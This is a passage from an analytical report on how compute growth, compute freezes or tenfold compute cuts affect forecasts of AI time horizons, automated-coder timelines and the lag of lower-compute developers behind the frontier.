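Diminishing returns change the result much more. Whitfill and colleagues repeated the forecast with the falling γ that the Llama and Qwen data suggest, choosing the λ/β that best matched the record from 2018 to 2025. A one-week horizon then comes 7 years late instead of 2 years late, because the developer has to obtain the extra compute while growth is slow.

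They therefore treat the main forecast as a lower bound on the delay if returns diminish, and as an upper bound if returns increase. But the version with diminishing returns fits the historical record poorly. If γ falls while compute grows steadily, horizon growth should slow, whereas in the available data it has sped up.

### Horizons have doubled faster than every seven months

In January 2026, METR (2026) published estimates from a new set of tasks. On these tasks, the horizon had doubled every 131 days since 2023, compared with 165 days on the old tasks. Doubling every 131 days means growing 0.84 OOM, or 6.9×, a year. If horizon growth were still proportional to compute growth, with the ratio of about 1 seen in earlier years, OpenAI's R&D compute would have been growing nearly 7× a year instead of its actual 3.3×.

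Some of the increase comes from changes in measurement. When METR re-estimated the same models, its estimates fell by 35% and 57% for two versions of GPT-4 and rose by 55% for GPT-5. Lower estimates for old models and higher ones for recent models make the line steeper, even though the models themselves have not changed.

The horizon also grows more easily in some ranges than in others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Tasks that take a person 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for AI than 2-minute tasks. Outside that range, difficulty rose almost in proportion to the logarithm of human time. A model can therefore go from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one with much less improvement than it needs to go from 30 minutes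 to 5 hours.

In 2023 and 2024, the best models moved through the easy range. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports a horizon of 4 minutes for GPT-4 and 40 minutes for o1, released in December 2024. A power law fitted to growth that includes this stretch probably overstates how much a given increase in compute will add to longer horizons.

Lee puts Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, at 12 hours, which Lee says was twice the estimate for GPT-5.2, released two months earlier. OpenAI's models therefore went from 40 minutes to about 6 hours in a year. The easy range does not explain this ninefold increase, which lies entirely outside it. On the seven-month trend, the increase would have been 3.3-fold, to a little over 2 hours.

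The most recent measurements are the noisiest, because METR has few tasks that the best models fail. Its confidence interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours, and Lee thinks the apparent acceleration of early 2026 could be a statistical artefact. But even at 5 hours, the horizon would have doubled every 4.8 months since o1, so the speed-up is probably real, though its size is uncertain.

Progress outside METR's test suite may have been slower. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compares extrapolations of the METR trend with OpenAI's data on its internal work. The 80% horizon on those real tasks grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than the extrapolations implied. This suggests that a month of work on METR's scale should not be equated with a month of an employee's work. It doesn't support proportionality for METR's own measure, which Whitfill and colleagues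 forecast.

METR's November update, which added longer and more open-ended tasks, is consistent with this. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that models improved exponentially on tasks that a computer can check but were weaker on tasks that need judgment. For example, METR staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) nevertheless describes the abilities that matter for AI research as improving fast and becoming harder to measure.

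### Compute growth did not speed up to match

The forecast uses OpenAI's data, so OpenAI is a natural test case. On Epoch AI's rough estimates, its spending on R&D compute grew 1.8× from 2024 to 2025, or about 2.7× in FLOP after allowing for cheaper chips. By the model's ratio, o1's time horizon of 40 minutes should have grown to about 1 hour 50 minutes a year later, but GPT-5.2 reached about 6 hours.

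OpenAI's total computing fleet grew no faster than before either. Tom's Hardware reported that the company's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, gave its computing power as 0.2 gigawatts in 2023, 0.6 in 2024 and 1.9 in 2025, which is about a threefold increase each year. These figures match R&D compute only loosely, because they include compute that serves customers and because more efficient chips deliver more FLOP per watt.

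Serving customers probably took a growing share of the fleet. OpenAI told investors that the cost of running its models rose fourfold in 2025, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI expects $600 bn in compute spending through 2030 ahead of IPO* (2026). If that cost grew faster than the fleet, R&D compute grew more slowly than the fleet.

A separate test comes from METR's investigation of Anthropic, for which METR had access to internal data from August to October 2026. Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development* reports that METR was confident that faster scaling of training compute had not caused the speedup. The index tracks the logarithm of the time horizon, so the horizon should have grown faster too.

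METR attributes about 80% of the acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI in its own research, though it considers that share very uncertain. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) describes other substantial caveats, and once METR allows for them, its range for the speed-up widens to between 1.3 and 3 times. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may overstate progress, and growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most useful, so outsiders have to rely on METR's judgment.

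METR's statement concerns training compute, but the model also depends on experiment compute, so proportionality could still hold if experiment compute had accelerated. This is unlikely, because Anthropic's total compute spending has kept growing at roughly its usual 4× a year. An acceleration large enough to double the rate of progress would probably have raised that growth rate, unless the company moved a great deal of compute from customers to experiments while its revenue was growing quickly.

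The more likely explanation is that something other than compute became a larger input to software progress. It may be AI research labour, which the model excludes, or the new training methods behind reasoning models. Both effects could be temporary, since AI assistants could run short of useful experiments to help with, and post-training becomes expensive to scale once it is a large share of compute. But METR saw no sign of a serious bottleneck in algorithms, compute or data over the next 12 months, though it is not confident in that conclusion.

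### OpenAI's larger spending plans

OpenAI's compute spending plans have also changed since the forecast. In February 2026 its target was about $600 billion in total through 2030, well below the $1.4 trillion that its chief executive, Sam Altman, had mentioned earlier. By July the projection had risen to $750 billion, according to Hess (2026) in *OpenAI compute spending to reportedly rise from US$600B to US$750B*. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*, reports a figure of $856 billion from an investor presentation that month.

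Going from $600 billion to $856 billion adds 43%, or 0.15 OOM. If the increase applied equally to every year and every use, it would bring milestones forward by only about four months at the old growth rate, and by about 11 months in the slower period, when R&D compute grows at a third of that rate. Eleven months is less than a quarter of the four-year delay to the one-month horizon.

The timing of the spending matters more than the total, and the available projection still flattens around 2028. OpenAI expected to spend just over $25 billion on research compute in 2026 and $121 billion in 2028, according to a press report relayed in Instapundit's blog post *HEY, BIG SPENDER*. The projected figure is slightly higher for 2029 and lower for 2030. SiliconANGLE (2026) also gives $121 billion for 2028.

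Spending would therefore grow 2.2× a year from 2026 to 2028. That adds 0.34 OOM of compute a year, and cheaper chips add another 0.17. The total of 0.51 OOM a year is almost exactly the old trend of 3.3×. After 2028, all growth in compute would have to come from cheaper chips. These figures date from before the July revision, which may have moved the period of flat spending later.

It is also uncertain whether OpenAI can pay for its plan. The July presentation forecasts that it will spend $278 billion more than it takes in between 2026 and 2030, and the money it raised in March could run out in 2028, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI projections point to a massive $278 billion cash burn through 2030*. In November, Mark Moerdler, an analyst at the brokerage Bernstein, added up OpenAI's disclosed contracts and got $614 billion through 2030, about 28% less than the July plan. Delayed or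 cancelled data centres could lower that total, as 杨 (2026) reports in *伯恩斯坦：OpenAI 至 2030 年算力基础设施支出或达 6140 亿美元*.

### Which conclusions survive

The published dates are now outdated. Starting from Opus 4.6's 12 hours in February 2026, a one-month horizon is 3.8 doublings away. It would arrive around May 2027 at four months per doubling, or around May 2028 at seven. OpenAI's current plan has research spending levelling off after both dates, so the one-month horizon at 50% should slip little, if at all. The 4-year delay that Whitfill and colleagues calculated depended on the milestone falling after the spending slowdown.

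The pattern of delays still holds, and it now applies to more distant milestones. A one-year horizon, about 2,000 working hours, is 7.4 doublings from Opus 4.6. At seven months per doubling, it would be due in mid-2030. If compute growth dropped to a third of its previous rate at the end of 2028, about a year and a half before that date, the milestone would arrive three years late under the model. Later milestones would still slip more than earlier ones even if software did not follow compute at all.

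Recent progress has not been strictly proportional to compute growth. Progress at Anthropic nearly doubled in speed without an acceleration in training compute, and OpenAI's time horizon grew much faster than its R&D compute. Compute growth could still matter, though. If the old rate of progress is 1, the recent rate is 1.9. If the old part still follows compute but the extra 0.9 does not, halving compute growth reduces the rate to 0.5 + 0.9 = 1.4, a fall of 26%. If the extra progress also follows compute, because AI assistants need chips to run and experiments to work on, the rate falls by 50%.

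If a slowdown starts now, the two cases differ by a few months on near-term milestones. If compute growth halved at the end of November 2026, a one-month time horizon otherwise expected in May 2027 would arrive about two months late in the first case and six in the second.

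## A compute freeze and a tenfold cut in the AI Futures Model

In Whitfill and colleagues' model, only experiment compute improves software. In the AI Futures Model, whose elasticity of 0.4 appeared earlier, software progress also depends on researchers and the help they get from AI systems. Forecasters have used the AI Futures Model to estimate what happens if compute stops growing or if a developer loses nine tenths of its compute.

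### How the model dates an automated coder

The AI Futures Project, a small research group, released the AI Futures Model in December 2025 with an interactive website. The accompanying post, *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), counts an AI as an automated coder if a leading AI project could remove its human coders, run the AI on 5% of the project's compute, and progress as fast as it would with human coders and no AI.

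To estimate when this milestone will arrive, the modellers plot METR's time horizons against effective compute instead of calendar time, and extend the curve to the horizon they think an automated coder would need. That gives the effective compute required. The model then simulates how quickly a leading developer reaches that level. Compute grows on a schedule that the modellers set, and software efficiency follows the research-production law. Research effort depends on experiment compute, coding labour, and *research taste*, the skill of choosing good experiments and learning from them.

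The model's schedule already includes a slowdown. Growth in experiment compute falls from about 3× a year at present to about 2× a year by 2030, while staff growth falls from about 2× to 1.5×. Expecting compute to grow 2× a year after 2030 is therefore not a reason to push back the model's dates.

Comparing the new model with the project's previous forecast, published in April 2025, gives a rough estimate of the delay from such a slowdown. The new model's coding milestone is slightly more demanding than the old one's and is forecast about five years later. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* attributes about one of those years to slower projected growth in compute and staff, and another to counting experiment compute as an input to software progress, which the old model left out.

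### Stopping compute growth in 2027

With the model settings of Daniel Kokotajlo, a member of the project's core team, the automated coder arrives in about March 2030. If training compute and experiment compute both stop growing at the start of 2027, it arrives in 2039. The wait from the start of the freeze grows from a little over 3 years to more than 12, so progress is about 4× slower.

The factor of four is the product of two factors of about two. Compute growth supplies roughly half of the baseline growth in effective compute, so losing it doubles the wait from 3.2 years to 6.4. Software progress also averages about half its normal speed over the following years, which doubles the wait again to 12.8 years, ending in late 2039.

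The halving of software progress comes from the following estimates. Ten times more experiment compute raises research effort about 2.5-fold, and a hundred times more coding labour raises it perhaps 3-fold. At the growth rates the modellers expect, compute then raises research effort by 1.3× to 1.55× a year and staff by 1.1× to 1.2×. Taking 1.4× and 1.15× as typical values,

share of effort growth due to compute = log 1.4 / (log 1.4 + log 1.15) ≈ 0.7

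A freeze removes that 70%, so software progress eventually falls to 30% of its normal rate, though this takes years. The table below shows the decline, calculated from the research-production law assuming that software progress was steady before the freeze.

| Years since the freeze began | Software progress, share of normal | Average since the freeze began |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76% | 87% |
| 3 | 55% | 71% |
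| 5 | 45% | 63% |
| 12 | 34% | 48% |

The 48% in the bottom row is the "about half" in the decomposition.

The other factor of two is less certain because it assumes that compute and software contribute equally to progress, whereas software contributes most of it in most of the model's simulations. If software supplied two thirds of the growth and then slowed by half with compute frozen, progress would continue at a third of the old rate, a 3× slowdown. The 4× figure comes from running the full model, so it doesn't depend on equal contributions, but explaining it as two factors of two does.

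These figures leave out the growing help that AI gives to researchers. That help makes labour a larger source of progress, which reduces the effect of a freeze. But the more coding labour a developer has, the more experiments limit its research, and in the model coding labour alone can raise research effort at most about 15-fold. The two effects may roughly cancel.

### Why a freeze in 2029 costs only a year

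If compute growth stops at the start of 2029 instead, the automated coder arrives in March 2031, about 2.2 years after the freeze begins. On the baseline it arrives 1.2 years after that date, so the freeze delays it by one year, compared with nine years for a freeze that starts two years earlier.

Most of the difference comes from how much progress remains when the freeze starts. By 2029 the developer has already made most of the progress it needs, and the freeze doesn't change the baseline path for 2027 and 2028. But if a freeze always slowed progress 4×, the remaining 1.2 years would become almost five. The actual slowdown is less than 2×, so the freeze must also slow progress less in its early years.

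One reason is that software progress averages 87% of normal in the first year, as the software table shows. The other is that the model tracks a developer's accumulated training compute, the total it has ever used. A freeze stops yearly compute use from growing, but the total keeps rising because the developer is still using compute.

If a developer's yearly compute has been tripling, its total so far is slightly less than one year of use at today's rate. One more year at that rate multiplies the total by 2.1, compared with 3 on the baseline. The total reaches 3.2 times its starting value after two years, compared with 9 times on the baseline, and only 14 times after twelve years. In percentage terms, accumulated compute therefore grows quickly at first, then very slowly.

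The next table combines the two effects into a rough hand estimate of the delay, assuming that compute and software each grow 3× a year before the freeze and that software growth then slows as in the table above.

| Baseline arrival, years after the freeze begins | Arrival with the freeze | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.4 years | 0.4 years |
| 2 | 3.7 years | 1.7 years |
| 3 | 7.1 years | 4.1 years |

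Tripling the distance makes the delay ten times longer. Under the simple rule, L / r, it would make the delay three times longer.

The hand calculation gives shorter delays than the full model. For the 2029 freeze, it stretches a 1.2-year wait to 1.8 years, compared with 2.2 in the model. For the 2027 freeze, it stretches a 3.2-year wait to about 8 years, compared with 12 or more in the model. Part of the gap probably comes from AI assistance, which speeds up the baseline just before the milestone but is postponed by a freeze. Staff growth may also contribute, because the table holds it constant for the whole wait.

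The simple rule comes close to the model for the 2029 freeze but not for the 2027 freeze. If software is unaffected and compute supplies half of growth, the rule doubles every wait. For the 2029 freeze it gives 2.4 years, against the model's 2.2. The two are close because the compute that keeps accumulating makes up for the slight loss of software progress. For the 2027 freeze the rule gives 6.4 years, about half the model's figure. Assuming that software progress drops to 30% of its normal rate on the first day gives about 21 years for that freeze, which is too long.

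The baseline date has moved since these runs. About three months after releasing the model, the AI Futures Project reported that Kokotajlo's median date for the automated coder had moved earlier from late 2029. With an earlier baseline, a freeze at the start of 2027 falls closer to the milestone and delays it less. If the milestone were due 18 months after the freeze, the hand calculation would give a delay of about 11 months.

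A freeze also lengthens the period between the automated coder and superintelligence, which is 1.33 years in the baseline. The model defines superintelligence as an AI whose lead over the best humans, at virtually all cognitive tasks, is twice the best humans' lead over the median professional. The period grows to about 4 years with the 2029 freeze, roughly triple the baseline, and to well over 5 years with the 2027 freeze. The real slowdown is probably larger, because the model doesn't include AI systems that help design and build chips, which would speed up the baseline but do little for a developer whose compute can't grow.

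### A tenfold cut compared with a freeze

Another 2026 exercise with the model simulates a developer that loses 90% of its R&D compute, which includes the chips that run AI researchers. The developer cuts compute for training, experiments and AI researchers by the same proportion. Progress between two given milestones then takes about 6× as long in the median simulation, with an 80% interval of 3.5× to 8×.

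The 6× slowdown is measured against a freeze, in which compute and labour stop growing when the developer reaches the earlier milestone. The cut also reduces compute to a tenth at that point. A developer whose compute kept growing would be faster than either, so the slowdown against an ordinary baseline is much larger than 6×. The 2029 freeze lengthened the last step to superintelligence from 1.33 years to about 4, and six times 4 years is 24 years, or 18× the baseline. That figure is only a rough guide, because the freeze in that run began two years before the automated coder, but it suggests that applying the 6× directly to a published forecast would greatly understate the delay.

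The timing of the cut matters much less than the timing of a freeze. With the modellers' median settings, the slowdown ranges from 5.2× to about 6×, depending on the capability level when the cut happens. If the cut comes two years before the automated coder, the median slowdown across all simulations is about 5×. Human researchers do more of the work at that stage, so research depends somewhat less on chips.

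### Why old compute and new software should not be multiplied

The standard version of the model, like several other models of AI progress, calculates effective compute by multiplying accumulated training compute by current software efficiency. This works well enough while compute grows smoothly, but it gives bad answers for a sudden cut.

In economic terms, accumulated compute is a *stock* and the compute used each year is a *flow*, like the water in a bath and the water coming from the tap. Losing chips reduces the flow but not the stock, and the developer keeps the model it has already trained.

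Suppose a developer's best model has 10 units of effective compute, and the developer spends 10 units of compute a year until it loses 90% of its chips and can spend only 1 unit a year. Software efficiency is 1 today and triples over the next year. For simplicity, software improves on schedule in every row below.

| Way of counting | Effective compute just after the cut | One year later |
|---|---|---|
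| Cut accumulated compute tenfold, multiply by current software | 1 | 6 |
| Keep accumulated compute, multiply by current software | 10 | 33 |
| Keep the existing model, add new compute at the software efficiency of the time | 10 | 11.8 |
| The same method with no cut | 10 | 28.2 |

Cutting the accumulated total overstates the slowdown, because it instantly makes the developer's best model ten times worse, as if the company had deleted the model and retrained it on the smaller budget.

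Carrying over the compute total and multiplying it by next year's software understates the slowdown. The formula applies new methods to training runs that finished before those methods existed, so the developer's effective compute more than triples after it uses only one more unit of compute. In the table, the developer with a tenth of the chips ends up ahead of the one that lost none.

The 6× result uses the third method, which is the sensible one. It treats all training as one continuous run and counts each FLOP at the efficiency of the training techniques in use when the developer runs it. Real developers sometimes start a new model from scratch, which takes far longer with a tenth of the chips. The method leaves this out, so a real tenfold cut would probably slow progress somewhat more than in the simulations.

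### Deriving the slowdown factor

Let M be accumulated effective compute, F the training compute spent per year and A software efficiency. The continuous-run method is then

dM/dt = F × A

Dividing by M gives the growth rate of effective compute, which is the rate of AI progress:

g = F × A / M

If F is constant, the percentage change in g each year equals the growth rate of A minus g. Progress therefore speeds up when it is slower than software improvement, slows down when it is faster, and settles where the two are equal. A tenfold cut immediately reduces F, and therefore g, to a tenth of its old value. Progress then partly recovers, until it matches the rate at which the smaller developer improves its software.

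Let s be that software growth rate. Under the research-production law, s is proportional to research effort divided by A^β, where β describes how much harder improvements become as efficiency rises. Let k be the factor by which the cut reduces research effort, and let N be the overall slowdown, which is s for the developer whose compute is frozen divided by s for the developer whose compute is cut, at the same capability level.

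Once g has settled at s, the equation for g becomes

A = s × M / F

At the same M, the cut developer has a tenth of the F and an Nth of the s. Its software efficiency is therefore 10/N times that of the frozen developer. It needs better software to reach the same capability with less compute, and better software makes further improvements harder to find. The slowdown is the loss of research effort multiplied by this extra difficulty:

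N = k × (10/N)^β

Collecting the Ns on one side gives

**N = (k × 10^β)^(1/(1+β))**

This closed form is reconstructed from the equations of the modified model, and its limits match those of the original derivation. If β is 0, improvements never get harder and N = k, so the only loss is in research effort. If β is very large, software hardly improves for anyone, progress comes almost entirely from compute itself, and N approaches 10. In between, N is a geometric average of k and 10, with weights of 1 and β.

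With k = 2.5 and β = 1, N is the square root of 25, or 5. At any given capability level, the cut developer has twice the software efficiency of the frozen one. It has 2.5 times less research effort and each improvement is twice as hard, so it progresses a fifth as fast.

The same derivation gives N for the two faulty ways of counting. If the cut applied to accumulated compute, the developer would need ten times better software at every capability level, and N would be k × 10^β = 25. If the accumulated total stayed constant, both developers would need the same software, and N would be k = 2.5. Choosing between stock and flow changes N by a factor of ten, more than the whole range of the simulations.

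The simulated median of 6 is higher than 5, probably because k rises during the simulated period. In the model, research effort depends on both experiment compute and coding labour. When AI systems make coding labour plentiful, experiments become the bottleneck, and the elasticity of research effort with respect to compute rises from about 0.4 towards 0.65. At 0.65, a tenfold cut in compute reduces research effort 4.5-fold, compared with 2.5-fold at 0.4.

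| β | N if k = 2.5 | N if k = 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.5 | 4.5 |
| 0.6 | 4.2 | 6.0 |
| 1 | 5.0 | 6.7 |
| 2 | 6.3 | 7.6 |
| Very large | 10 | 10 |

The row for β = 0.6 corresponds to compute growth of 5× a year and software progress of 3× at an elasticity of 0.4. It gives a slowdown of about 4× when people still do most of the coding, and 6× once experiments are the bottleneck.

The simple rule implies a much shorter delay for the same cut. Suppose that software progress alone adds one OOM a year and that a milestone is 3 OOMs away, so a developer whose compute is frozen needs three years to reach it. If a tenfold cut in compute leaves software progress unaffected, it adds one year however distant the milestone is, for a total of four years. In the model, the total is 18 years.

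The rule is adequate when compute starts growing again, since a tenfold loss then delays milestones by at most 17 months. With no new chips, nothing makes up for research getting harder, and the wait grows in proportion to the progress still needed. Before choosing between the two calculations, a forecaster therefore needs to know what happens to a developer's chip supply after it loses 90% of its compute.

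### Inputs that come from polls and guesses

*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* acknowledges that only some of its parameters have an empirical basis and that the rest are intuitive guesses. Several parameters that matter for compute come from asking researchers to imagine situations none of them has experienced.

The derivation depends most on the polled elasticity of 0.4. It also assumes that this elasticity stays the same over the whole tenfold range, but researchers who lost 90% of their compute might be unable to run any test at a useful scale. In that case k would be larger than 2.5, even before AI systems took over the coding.

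Errors in the poll have a moderate effect on both results. If β is 1, N is proportional to the square root of k, so doubling k from 2 to 4 raises the slowdown from 4.5× to 6.3×. For the freeze, halving the elasticity from 0.4 to 0.2 raises the average speed of software progress over twelve years from 48% to 64% of normal and lowers the overall slowdown from about 4× to about 3×.

The estimated gain from unlimited coding labour has a 90% interval from 2× to 201×. This uncertainty matters little for a freeze in 2027 but a great deal for the years after the automated coder arrives. For research taste, the model assumes that each step up the scale of human ability multiplies the value of a researcher's ideas by the same factor. The modellers checked this assumption against a survey of 12 people, which they advise treating with great caution.

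Most of the uncertainty in N comes from the current rate of software progress, which can in principle be measured. If software has improved quickly while research effort grew at its known rate, improvements can't be getting much harder, so β is small and N is closer to k. Slow software progress implies a large β and an N closer to 10. Published estimates of the rate vary widely, so the 80% interval is also wide, at 3.5× to 8×.

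For the freeze, the largest uncertainty is the distance to the milestone. Kokotajlo asks whether an automated coder needs a one-month horizon at 80% reliability or a hundred-year one. The shape of the horizon trend is equally uncertain. His preferred settings make each doubling of the horizon easier than the last. If the trend is exponential instead and everything else is unchanged, the automated coder arrives in 2034, five years later than with his settings, although a doubling time of about four months moves the date up to 2030.

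METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) criticises this sensitivity. The AI Futures Model has 33 parameters to the simpler model's 8, and changing only the one that controls how much easier each doubling gets could move the automated coder milestone from 2028 to 2049.

This uncertainty has a larger effect on the delay than on the baseline date, because the delay grows faster than the distance to the milestone. If the automated coder is due in mid-2028, a freeze at the start of 2027 delays it by about 11 months in the hand calculation. If it is due at the start of 2034, the same freeze lengthens the wait from seven years to about 28. Even that figure assumes staff keeps growing by at least half every year until the 2050s, which no company could manage.

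## How far developers with less compute trail the frontier

Some developers have worked for years with a tenth of the leaders' compute or less, a loose real-world counterpart to the simulated cuts in the AI Futures Model. A developer that stays one OOM behind is in the same position as one that lost 90% of its compute and then resumed growing at the old rate, so its lag behind the best models is a rough test of L / r.

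### The gap in compute

In 2025, Anthropic spent over ten times more on compute than the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI (also called Z.ai, maker of the GLM models) combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). Each therefore trailed Anthropic by more than one order of magnitude in compute spending, and trailed OpenAI by even more.

Those totals include compute for experiments and for serving customers, but the gap between single training runs looks similar. Epoch AI estimates that Kimi K2.5, which the Chinese developer Moonshot released in January 2026, took 5.8×10^24 FLOP to train. Its estimate for GPT-5, released in August 2025, is 11 times as high, but Epoch marks it as speculative.

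Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates from satellite images and other evidence that Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, which runs on the company's own Ascend chips, had the computing power of 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips in August 2026. That is 7% of the capacity of the largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, as Epoch AI reported in November. The gap is 14-fold, or 1.15 OOMs. The world's largest AI data centre had about 80,000 H100-equivalents in August 2024, according to Epoch AI, so Horinger was two years behind.

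Epoch AI projects that by early 2028 Horinger will have 141,000 H100-equivalents and Meta's Hyperion will have 3.7 million, about 26 times as many. But Horinger is only one site, and Chinese developers also rent chips abroad, so this ratio probably overstates the gap between the companies.

### How long the lag is

Most measurements of the lag compare closed models with *open-weight* models, whose parameters anyone can download. Many low-compute developers are Chinese companies that release open weights, so low-compute developers partly overlap with open-weight developers.

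Epoch AI found in October 2025 that the best open-weight models had trailed the frontier by an average of 3 months on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), and it put the average at 4 months for January to May 2026. For each day in the latter period, it took the best open-weight model available and found the latest date on which the leading model was not significantly better. It counted the leading model as not significantly better if the open model beat it in at least 5% of resamples of the benchmark data.

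That criterion is easy for the follower to meet. When Epoch AI required the open model's central estimate to be higher than the older leader's, the lag grew to 6 months. This stricter criterion is closer to what L / r describes.

The gap in index points suggests a similar or longer lag. It averaged 8 points (90% interval 7 to 11), and the frontier has been rising 14 points a year, so the gap equals about 7 months of progress (6 to 9 months).

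Tests of hacking skill give comparable figures. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026 by the UK government's AI Security Institute, put two Chinese open-weight models 4 to 7 months behind the frontier. On 70 short tasks, Zhipu's GLM-5.2 matched closed models released 4 months earlier, and DeepSeek V4-Pro matched one released 5 months earlier.

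AISI also had the models attack a simulated company network, a 32-step exercise that it estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as a closed model almost 7 months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was 7 months older and was not a leading model for cyber skills even at release, so DeepSeek's lag on this exercise was longer than the headline range. AISI gives the network results less weight because it has few such exercises.

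The lag on AISI's tests was 6 to 10 months for most of 2025 and has since narrowed. But two closed models made unusually large jumps in April 2026, and AISI says its result does not predict whether open models will match them. AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), later tested Moonshot's Kimi K3. The Decoder reported that it beat GLM-5.2 but trailed the leading American models by a wide margin on offensive cyber tasks.

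Two other measurements give a lag of 3 to 6 months. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that GLM-5.2's overall ability in June 2026 was similar to that of GPT-5.2, released six months earlier. The newest figures are from *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026), which on 3 December put Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind the frontier and Amazon's Ergo 177 days behind.

Amazon's model was further behind than Moonshot's even though Amazon owns far more AI chips, so compute isn't the only thing that determines a developer's position. The "open-weight lag" is the lag of whichever open model is best at the time, so a typical developer with a tenth of the leaders' compute is probably further behind than that.

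### What makes up the difference

For a tenfold gap in compute, the formula gives a lag of 10 months if software improves 3× a year and 7 months if it improves 10×. Most measured lags are shorter, and the real gap in compute may be more than tenfold.

If effective compute grows 1.18 OOMs a year, followers who lag the frontier by 4 to 6 months are short 0.39 to 0.59 OOMs of effective compute, or 2.5× to 3.9×. They have therefore made up a factor of roughly 2.6 to 4 of a 10× compute gap. If software improves 10× a year, they have made up only 1.4× to 2.7×.

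Distillation probably accounts for much of this. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of training on Claude's answers. MiniMax allegedly had at least 10 million exchanges with Claude, which Epoch AI estimates at about 100 billion tokens. That would be plenty, since researchers distilled DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 into smaller models using only about 4 billion tokens.

How much of R1's performance a distilled copy retains depends on the copy's size and on the test. R1 uses 37 billion parameters at a time and scores 71.5% on GPQA Diamond. A distilled copy with 32 billion parameters scores 62.1%, and one with 1.5 billion scores 33.8%. The smallest copy comes much closer to R1 on the MATH benchmark, where it scores 83.9% and R1 scores 97.3%. A developer that needs a model for one kind of problem can therefore save far more compute than one that wants a generally capable model.

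Epoch AI guesses that distillation narrows a tenfold compute gap by "several times" without closing it, which is consistent with the factor of 2.6 to 4. The evidence is thin. It combines studies that measured savings in training data with others that measured savings in model size, and neither converts neatly into FLOP. Distillation also doesn't replace reinforcement learning, so followers still have to build their own training tasks and pay for the runs.

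Followers also copy methods. After OpenAI released o1, several other developers produced reasoning models within months. Epoch AI estimates that R1 took about a tenth of o1's training compute, though its figure for o1 is speculative. In an older case from biology, a small academic team built RoseTTAFold, a program that predicts protein structures, within seven months of the release of DeepMind's AlphaFold 2, knowing only the outline of its design. RoseTTAFold took about half the compute but was less accurate, scoring 80% on a standard measure against AlphaFold 2's 90%.

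Copying has a minimum delay, because even a follower that learns a new method on the day of its release still has to train a model with it. Epoch AI considers three months a plausible length for such a run, which is about as long as the shortest measured lags. MiniMax and Zhipu still spend much more on experiments than on final training runs, so they evidently can't get everything they need from other companies' discoveries. Leading developers also read the papers of open-weight developers, which reduces the advantage followers get from copying.

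A developer with little compute could also catch up by inventing better methods faster than its rivals, but Epoch AI doubts that this happens much. Transformer-based language models, scaling laws and reasoning models all came from OpenAI and Google, and early-career researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, after adjusting for the cost of living.

Part of the difference may not be real, because developers can train for well-known benchmarks. CAISI tested this with PortBench, a private set of tasks in which a model rewrites a program in another language. GLM-5.2 scored 75% on the public SWE-bench Verified, within 6 points of GPT-5.5, but trailed it by 36 points on PortBench (42% to 78%). PortBench is harder, which would widen the gap anyway, but CAISI also found GLM-5.2 significantly weaker on PortBench than Claude Opus 4.6, which it matched on cyber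 tasks.

Other unfamiliar tests give similar results. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports a lag of about 7 months on a test of whether models understand photographs of half-built IKEA furniture, which few developers are likely to have trained for. A comparison of public and private benchmarks found that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. Some of that difference could arise because testers often run open models through outside hosting companies to keep their questions secret, and those companies may serve a degraded version.

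If the true lag is 6 or 7 months and software improves 10× a year, the followers have made up little or none of a tenfold compute gap. The evidence that copying helps a lot therefore depends on how much one trusts public benchmarks and which estimate of software progress one uses.

### Catch-up progress of 16× to 60× a year

The rate of catch-up progress measures the benefit from copying more directly. An online analysis from late 2025 estimated this rate at 16× to 60× a year, several times most estimates of software progress at the frontier.

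The analyst took language models released from 2023 to 2025 and scored them on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which then averaged ten benchmarks. For each score level (5, 10, 15 and so on), the analyst picked out every model that had reached the level with less training compute than any model before it. A line through those models gives the yearly fall in compute at that level. The median yearly fall across levels was 16×, and a weighted average was 57×, which the analyst rounded to 60×.

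Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B outperformed the company's Qwen2.5-72B about 7.5 months after the older model's release, with an eleventh of the training compute. That is close to the 7.1 months expected on the 60× trend for an elevenfold reduction.

The estimates for single levels range from 2× to about 30,000× a year. One critic took this as a sign that the method is unreliable, and suspected that wasteful early models had inflated the result. At one level, the line begins with Grok 3, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached the same level about a week later with far less compute, a difference too large to come from a week of software progress. But when the analyst dropped Grok 3 and Llama 3.1 405B, the weighted average fell only to 44× and the median stayed at 16×.

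Other objections are harder to answer. Newer models are better adapted to the benchmarks, and more of the test questions have leaked into their training data. Reasoning models also replace some training compute with run-time compute. The newer Qwen model wrote about 60 million tokens to complete the index, compared with 8.5 million for the older one, so the extra compute needed each time someone uses it offsets part of the saving in training.

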